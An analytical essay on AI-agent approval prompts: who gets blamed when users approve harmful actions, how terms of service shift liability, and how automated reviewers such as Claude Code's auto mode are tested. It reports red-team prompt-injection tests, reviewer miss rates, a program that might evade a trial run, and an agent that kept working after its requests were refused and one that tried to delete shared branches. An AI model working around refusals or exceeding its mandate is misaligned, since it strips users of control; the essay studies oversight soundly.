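One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed and backup pumps started. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape, and a test two days earlier had left valves on the backup supply closed. According to Elish, the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which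 stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators had made things worse, but she objects that this explanation left out the designers who had provided no gauge, and the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Like the operators, a user who approves an unreadable command has to decide from a display that omits what she needs to know.

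Her other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, raises a problem with how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a bad handover can only count as the pilot's failure. Similarly, an agent that asks before it wipes a disk has worked as designed, so the only visible mistake is the user's.

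Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could tell something was wrong only when patients complained of pain, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish thinks it also mattered that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. A user with an approval on record is in a worse position than those technicians, because the record suggests that she could have known.

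A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. They also don't show that automation is dangerous, and Elish notes that it has made flying much safer. A system can prevent many accidents and still leave its operators with too much of the blame for the rest.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a human shares control of it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a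 score out of 100.

The version closest to an approval prompt has a machine driving toward the pedestrian and a human backup who fails to stop it. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the driving machine scored 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both cases. Having a human backup therefore lowered its score by about 16%. Participants rated each driver separately, so they could have blamed the human without blaming the machine any less.

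When only one driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. They blamed the machine less than the person only when both had made mistakes. An agent and its user likewise both make a mistake when the agent proposes a harmful action and the user approves it.

The size of the difference is uncertain. When both drivers had failed, humans scored 16.9 points higher than machines in the first study and 17.5 points higher in the second. The gap was 10.7 points in the fourth study and only 2.6 in the fifth, which was by far the largest, with 2,000 participants. The third study, where the driver had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found a gap of 3.6 points. Humans scored higher in all five studies, but a gap of two or three points would seldom matter to anyone deciding who was at fault.

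A person may get some blame just for using a machine. In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants put some blame on passengers who had no way to control their fully automated cars. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a later finding that people hold such passengers responsible partly because they expect them to foresee possible harm. People might therefore still blame an AI agent's users if its approval prompts were removed.

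Participants in these studies rated imaginary car crashes rather than deciding real court cases. An approving user also differs from the backup driver because she agrees to the action, while he fails to prevent it. Observers might blame her more for this, but the car studies can't show whether they would. Awad and colleagues worry most that jurors will react like their participants, in which case lawsuits would put too little pressure on companies to fix faulty machines. They suggest that national rules may be needed instead.

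### When oversight excuses a bad system

Requiring human oversight can also make it easier to adopt a system that people distrust. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that called for people to oversee software used in government decisions. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask. He argued that the policies also cause harm, because they reassure the public about flawed systems and shift responsibility from the people who chose a system to those who have to work with it.

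Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but it allowed judges to consult the scores as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the scores can't change a sentence, courts have no reason to use them, and if they can, the court's worries still apply.

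The shift in responsibility is clearest in a case from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but the chief's department, not the officers, had chosen the software.

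Green also claims that oversight rules would make leaders and vendors less accountable even if the overseers were good at their job. This is less convincing as a general rule. If an overseer can catch errors, it seems fair to hold her responsible for some of those she misses. It would still be wrong to excuse the vendor for building the errors in, but a few cases can't show how often vendors are excused.

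Green's argument fits some users of AI agents better than others. An employee whose company tells her to use an agent is much like the Detroit officers. Someone who installs an agent at home chose it herself and can stop using it, although she may have chosen it because it was supposed to ask before acting. Companies may also trust approval prompts without checking that they work, much as judges accepted employers' complaint procedures without examining them. Green wants government agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt a system.

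### What providers ask of their users

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers, the organizations that deploy agents and the people who use them should share the work of oversight, which "currently falls almost entirely on users". According to the paper, companies tell users to review and double-check what an agent does but give them almost no means of doing it well. Users are also trying to get their own work done while they supervise the agent.

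The position paper doesn't count companies' policies, but documents from two large providers mostly support its argument. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. They are also responsible for the agent's purchases and must raise any errors with their bank or payment company. Based on *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a page from ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI seems to have added these duties on September 30, after the position paper came out.

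Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its products for individuals, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does for her. She uses the service at her own risk and agrees not to rely on an action without checking it independently. If she suffers a loss, Anthropic owes her at most $100 or what she paid in the previous six months, whichever is more. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit would be $120. She also agrees to cover the company's losses if other people bring claims over her use of the service. The company acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow such limits, so they may not always be enforceable.

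Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI companies to accept defined duties of loyalty and care, reviewed the terms of four consumer products, including ChatGPT and Claude. It classed all four as "implicit risk allocation" and found that paying for a consumer subscription made no material difference.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim holds up better for legal responsibility than for the work of checking. In August 2026, Anthropic still told users of Claude Code, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." In its November documentation, Anthropic says that auto mode, now the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, reviews actions "instead of you". The company also offers a sandbox that limits the files and network connections a command can reach. The software now does much of the checking, but under the consumer terms the user is still responsible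 for every action.

Providers do accept some legal risk. OpenAI promises to protect business customers against claims that its output infringes a copyright or similar right, unless they ignored or switched off its safety features. That promise doesn't help a customer whose files an agent has deleted.

Neither company makes the user's responsibility depend on whether she clicked "allow". She is already responsible for actions that nobody asked her about, so a recorded approval adds little under the contract. The record could matter more if a court refuses to enforce the terms, if a stranger the agent harmed sues, or if a regulator or a newspaper asks who was at fault.

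### Less harm, and more of it for users

A prompt can reduce harm and still leave users worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents propose 1,000 harmful actions that would each cost $1,000, and that prompts stop 14% of them. Without prompts, the provider bears half of the losses through refunds, settlements and lost customers. With prompts, it has a recorded approval for every harmful action that goes ahead, and it bears only 10%. Total losses fall from $1,000,000 to $860,000, but users' losses rise from $500,000 to $774,000.

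| | No prompts | Prompts, shares unchanged | Prompts, with recorded approvals shifting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1,000 | 860 | 860 |
| Total loss | $1,000,000 | $860,000 | $860,000 |
| Provider's share | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Provider's loss | $500,000 | $430,000 | $86,000 |
| Users' loss | $500,000 | $430,000 | $774,000 |

The prompts prevent $140,000 of harm, so they are not theater. If the provider and the users had kept bearing the same shares of the harm, each would have saved $70,000. But the recorded approvals also shift $344,000 of losses from the provider to the users, which leaves the users $274,000 worse off than without prompts. The provider saves $414,000, about five-sixths of it from the shift.

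Better prompts could make up for the shift. With these shares, users lose less than the original $500,000 if the prompts stop more than about 44% of the harmful actions. At the 59.6% catch rate in Yan's experiment, users would lose about $364,000.

But the shift also gives the provider less reason to improve the prompts. Suppose an improvement that costs $100,000 would raise the catch rate from 14% to 60% and prevent $460,000 of harm. The provider would save $230,000 if it bore half of the losses, but if it bore only a tenth, it would save $46,000 and lose money on the improvement.

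The example leaves out the time people spend on prompts, and nobody has measured how much a recorded approval changes what a provider pays. If the terms of service already leave the provider with very little of the loss, approvals can't reduce its share by much. Providers might also pass some of their savings on to users through lower prices, since Awad and colleagues note that manufacturers set prices to reflect the liability they expect. Even then, each loss would stay with the person who clicked, instead of being spread over every customer through a higher subscription price.

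Some losses affect people who are neither users nor providers. For example, an agent might email a client's medical history to the wrong address. The client would not have seen a prompt or agreed to any terms.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system has done. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A "deny" button would therefore not be enough, because it lets a person intervene but doesn't help her interpret what she is approving.

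The requirement about automation bias is the easiest to meet on paper, because a company could put a warning in the manual and have every reviewer sign it. But Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system's work. A company would need a seeded test to learn whether its reviewers could resist the bias. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision.

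These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems with uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the approval prompts that people see today, because an ordinary coding agent or email assistant isn't a high-risk system. An employer whose agent rejects job applicants would have to comply.

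### Do providers want to shift the blame?

Approval prompts could shift blame without any provider intending it. Elish writes that an operator can bear responsibility "accidentally or intentionally", so a critic who claims a provider meant to shift blame needs evidence beyond the shift itself.

An agent's terms of service are weak evidence of why it asks for approval, because lawyers put similar disclaimers in the terms of almost any business. ConductAtlas reports that 281 of the 343 companies and services it tracks, including Target and Ford, have a clause like OpenAI's about using other companies' apps at your own risk.

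Internal messages would be much better evidence, especially if they showed managers keeping a prompt for its value in court after a test had found that it stopped very little. A company's conduct could also be evidence, for example if it carefully stored every click but never tested what its users catch, or if it responded to each complaint by producing the customer's approval. No evidence of this kind about Anthropic or OpenAI appears to be public.

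Anthropic's change of default counts against the charge, because a provider that wanted approvals on record would have had good reason to keep its prompts. If auto mode lets through a command that destroys a customer's work, the company can't point to the customer's approval, and its own reviewer will have made the mistake. The car experiments suggest that this leaves the company worse off, because participants blamed a machine more when its backup was another machine.

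The change isn't decisive evidence, though. The company gave up little contractual protection, since its consumer terms make users responsible for actions in either mode. Fewer interruptions also make a product easier to sell, and a provider may value that more than a log of approvals. One company's decision in 2026 also doesn't show why it originally added the prompts, or why other companies keep theirs.

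Researchers could test whether a recorded approval shifts blame more easily than they could find out why a company wanted one. They could give mock jurors the same story about an agent that wiped a customer's files, and vary whether the customer had approved the command and whether the prompt had named the files. Jurors might reasonably blame her more if the prompt had named the files. If they blamed her just as much for approving a command she couldn't have understood, the recorded approval would be shifting blame to her for harm she had no way to foresee.

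## What would make an approval prompt protect?

The simplest change to an approval prompt is to show it less often. Asking about every action gives a person more chances to refuse a harmful one, but each prompt also leaves them less attention for later prompts.

### How often to ask

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan studies this trade-off with a simulated reviewer. Software gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and refers the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, this happens at the 65th review.

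| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions referred at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions get through when the software refers every action, and 42% get through when it refers 64% of all actions. The 42% includes both the dangerous actions that the software never referred and those that the tired reviewer approved.

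This result follows from the assumption that reviewers become less reliable with each extra review. If they do, letting them skip enough harmless actions will help, but a simulation can't show that real people behave this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study to measure how quickly people's reliability declines.

The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh and never recovers with rest. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If most people are like them, prompting less often might keep their catch rate from falling to 5%, but wouldn't raise it much above 17% unless people also took each prompt more seriously because prompts were rarer.

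The software also has to avoid asking unnecessary questions. When Turan set it so that no dangerous action ran without review, it also sent nearly all the safe ones for review. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, with disguised commands and harmless ones that looked alarming, so everyday actions should be easier to sort.

### What users do when asked too often

People who are tired of prompts can switch them off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers much the same in practice. Someone with the Python rule would never see a prompt for "python3 setup.py". Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all prompts.

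Some of these users may have been working in a disposable container, where bypassing prompts is reasonable, but the figures don't show how many. Because some users bypass prompts, a test of only the prompts people answer will overstate how well prompts protect users as a whole. If people stop 60% of the harmful actions they are asked about, but a quarter of all harmful actions happen in sessions without prompts, the overall catch rate is only 45%.

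Software could instead predict what the user would decide. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in imaginary situations. Their system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and 94.4% of its high-confidence predictions were correct.

Those participants were making decisions about scenarios and had no work to get back to. A system that learned from clicks made during a working day might learn the user's bad habits as well as her wishes. Salerno and colleagues warn of this risk in their study of software practitioners, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

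### Asking only about what matters

Prompts would be much rarer if agents asked only about actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by software built on the company's models, and classed 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user who now gets 125 prompts a day would get one. The estimate is rough because a model classified the actions, and some of them may have been part of tests.

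In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% over requests they hadn't expected. These habits are self-reported, and no one appears to have tested whether people catch the same dangerous action more often when prompts are rare. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't help, but 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

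Irreversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. Reading someone's private messages changes nothing on her computer, so software might not count it as irreversible, but she can't take back what the agent has learned. A change to a spreadsheet is easy to undo, but undoing it prevents harm only if somebody notices the wrong number before the company acts on it.

### Saying what will happen

A prompt that reads "this will delete your source code" is easier to judge than one that reads "make clean && make". But the software first has to determine that the command will do this. *Shall We Approve?* uses this command as an example because its effect depends on a project file called a Makefile. In one project the command removes only temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code.

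The paper's own system, Caper, runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a snapshot of the workspace and cuts off the network, then records what the command changes, which sensitive files it reads and what it tries to contact. A model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's task. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the snapshot.

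The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approving model that could read the conversation but had no report of the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the project's files reduced the harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

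These results are about a model, and people might ignore the same report. The trial run could also miss a malicious program that detects the test and waits until it is over to act. Caper's evaluation did not include attackers who tried this.

A study of whether describing consequences helps people must separate the effect of how a prompt presents facts from the effect of how many facts it gives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* assigns 80 volunteers to four interfaces, two of which contain identical facts. One of these lists past actions chronologically, and the other links them to the consequence of the action awaiting approval. With 20 people per interface, the study can reliably detect only large differences.

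Chrome's certificate warnings, described earlier, suggest that naming the specific problem helps. Giving people more to read may not help, since Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of practitioners sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. They recommend that a prompt say whether and how the user can undo the action. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

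### Approving a plan

Agents could also ask people to approve a plan once and then carry out the steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but nobody has measured how many dangerous plans they catch.

Plans also leave out details, so, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Anthropic gives an example based on its own incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine, but a plan that said "delete old branches" would still have looked fine to her.

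More frequent checks may help with this, and people seem willing to make them. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished work. People who prefer these checks may still miss the dangerous step. Plan approval would probably protect more if software also enforced the plan, for example by blocking any deletion outside the folders listed in the plan.

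### Forbidding some actions

Some approval prompts are unnecessary because the user already knows her answer. In the practitioner survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. A fixed prohibition enforces that answer every time, even when she is tired. But only a few of the people who wrote standing rules for Yan chose "never", so software may need to suggest prohibitions or include some by default.

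Some companies already combine prohibitions with automated review. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own customers. They show that people can work with such limits, but they include no figures for the harm prevented.

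A prohibition is weak if it depends on how a command is worded. *Shall We Approve?* also tested CARE, a system that checks commands against fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a model. When a tool concealed the harm, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ended badly with CARE and 71.6% with no approval. Making a folder read-only would protect its files regardless of the command's name.

An agent may also work around a refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. The researchers suggest letting users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. "Don't do anything that requires my password" is broader than "don't read this password file", and the software would have to enforce it against commands nobody had anticipated.

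### Making mistakes reversible

If a user can undo an action, approving it by mistake does less harm. This is true even when she hasn't read the prompt, as long as someone notices the damage in time. Practitioners already rely on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code.

*Shall We Approve?* tested YoloFS, a system that relies heavily on the agent to notice harm. After each command, the agent sees a summary of the files it changed and can undo the changes. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden harm. In 33 of the other 36, the damage remained at the end. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended badly, about half the rate without approval. The two systems ran in different software, so undoing may not explain the whole difference.

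Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, restoring the files doesn't make the password secret again. In a broader set of 682 tasks, which included leaks, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% without approval. The difference is small enough to be chance, and there is no sign that undo helped. An agent with access to passwords or the network therefore needs something to stop harmful actions before they happen.

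### Planting harmless test prompts

A company could test what its users catch by occasionally showing them a dangerous-looking request that does nothing. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, much as the TSA inserts fake bombs into X-ray images. Anthropic's tester experiment shows that such tests can be run safely.

Suppose a user answers 100 prompts a day and one in 200 is a test. She would see ten tests in a month of 20 working days. If she catches half of such commands on average, she could catch anywhere from two to eight in a given month, so the company shouldn't judge her on one month. But the results of 1,000 users would give it a good estimate of how well the prompt works overall. The company could then change the prompt's wording for half of them and see whether that half caught more.

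Tests might also keep people alert, but no one appears to have tried them on agents' users for long enough to find out. If real threats are rarer than tests, people may learn that an alarming command is probably a test and approve it to get on with their work. Telling them immediately what they had approved, and what it would have destroyed, might prevent that. The tests also take time, and users may resent an employer that tries to trick them.

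### Interrupting an agent at work

Many experienced users let the agent act without approving each action, and stop it if they see it going wrong. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

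Practitioners describe the same habit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step. About half set limits in advance, and about half checked the final result. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many evidently combine these methods.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still supervising their agents. It argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder is more skeptical of the same figures in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still did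 not interrupt about 91% of turns.

Like an approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions people stopped. The reasons for interrupting suggest that few interruptions were about danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

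Interruption works only if the user is watching and can act faster than the agent. A user may have several minutes to notice that the agent has chosen a bad design, but a command can delete a folder in less than a second. The user also may not be watching. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once, and that he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Interruption is a good replacement for approving routine steps, but fast and irreversible actions still need a check before they happen.

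### Does the automated reviewer meet the five criteria?

Auto mode makes that check without asking the user. It became Claude Code's default on some plans in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

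The five criteria for real protection apply to auto mode as much as to a prompt. The first requires a named harm and a way of stopping it, and auto mode meets this. Anthropic gives it more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending private data elsewhere and disabling security logs. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. For riskier actions, a model quickly decides whether to block the action before it runs. If it decides to block, it reasons more carefully before giving a final answer. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision.

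The second criterion is what difference the measure makes. Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

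Apart from the tester experiment, Anthropic's most direct comparison of auto mode with human approval comes from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session, with "serious" meaning at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones.

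This doesn't show that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, and mistakes in that work were more likely to count as serious.

Measuring serious harm only among flagged sessions can also mislead, because the rate depends on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode led to 63 sessions with serious harm over the same amount of work. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode was safer. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report serious harm as a share of all sessions, and ideally assign the mode at random.

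Counting how often auto mode blocks something doesn't solve the problem either. Gusto, a software company, found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that auto mode works. But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, those mistakes alone would put at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions. Gusto would need to know how many of its blocks were correct.

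The third criterion calls for tests that auto mode could fail, run by someone with no stake in the result. Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted made-up attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed auto mode. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

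The unseen attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic couldn't tailor its changes to them. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement seems real. The 7% doesn't measure how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary work. Those actions are usually less malicious, but they may also be harder to distinguish from what the user wanted.

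A second outside test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But when the latest Claude models ran with prompts bypassed and no automated reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average.

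Both outside companies were working with Anthropic, which published the results itself. Independent tests have also found dangerous actions that auto mode let through, although *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode with other companies' models.

Auto mode does well on the fourth criterion, changing after a failure. After Apollo's tests, Anthropic gave the reviewing model more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Auto mode now also refuses to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. The mistakes about permission have been harder to fix. In March, Anthropic said it had tried rewriting the model's instructions but had found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

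The record is mixed on the last criterion, that public claims shouldn't go beyond the evidence. The August article says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. But the update that Anthropic added in October says "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", without mentioning the risky actions that auto mode fails to block. The update was for users of most Claude apps, many of whom may never read the test results.

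The advice to review high-stakes changes oneself also depends on people doing it well. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. He chooses to review a few actions whose risks he understands, which is different from answering a hundred prompts in the middle of other work. He may well catch more than Anthropic's testers did, but no one has tested this by planting a dangerous command among his prompts.
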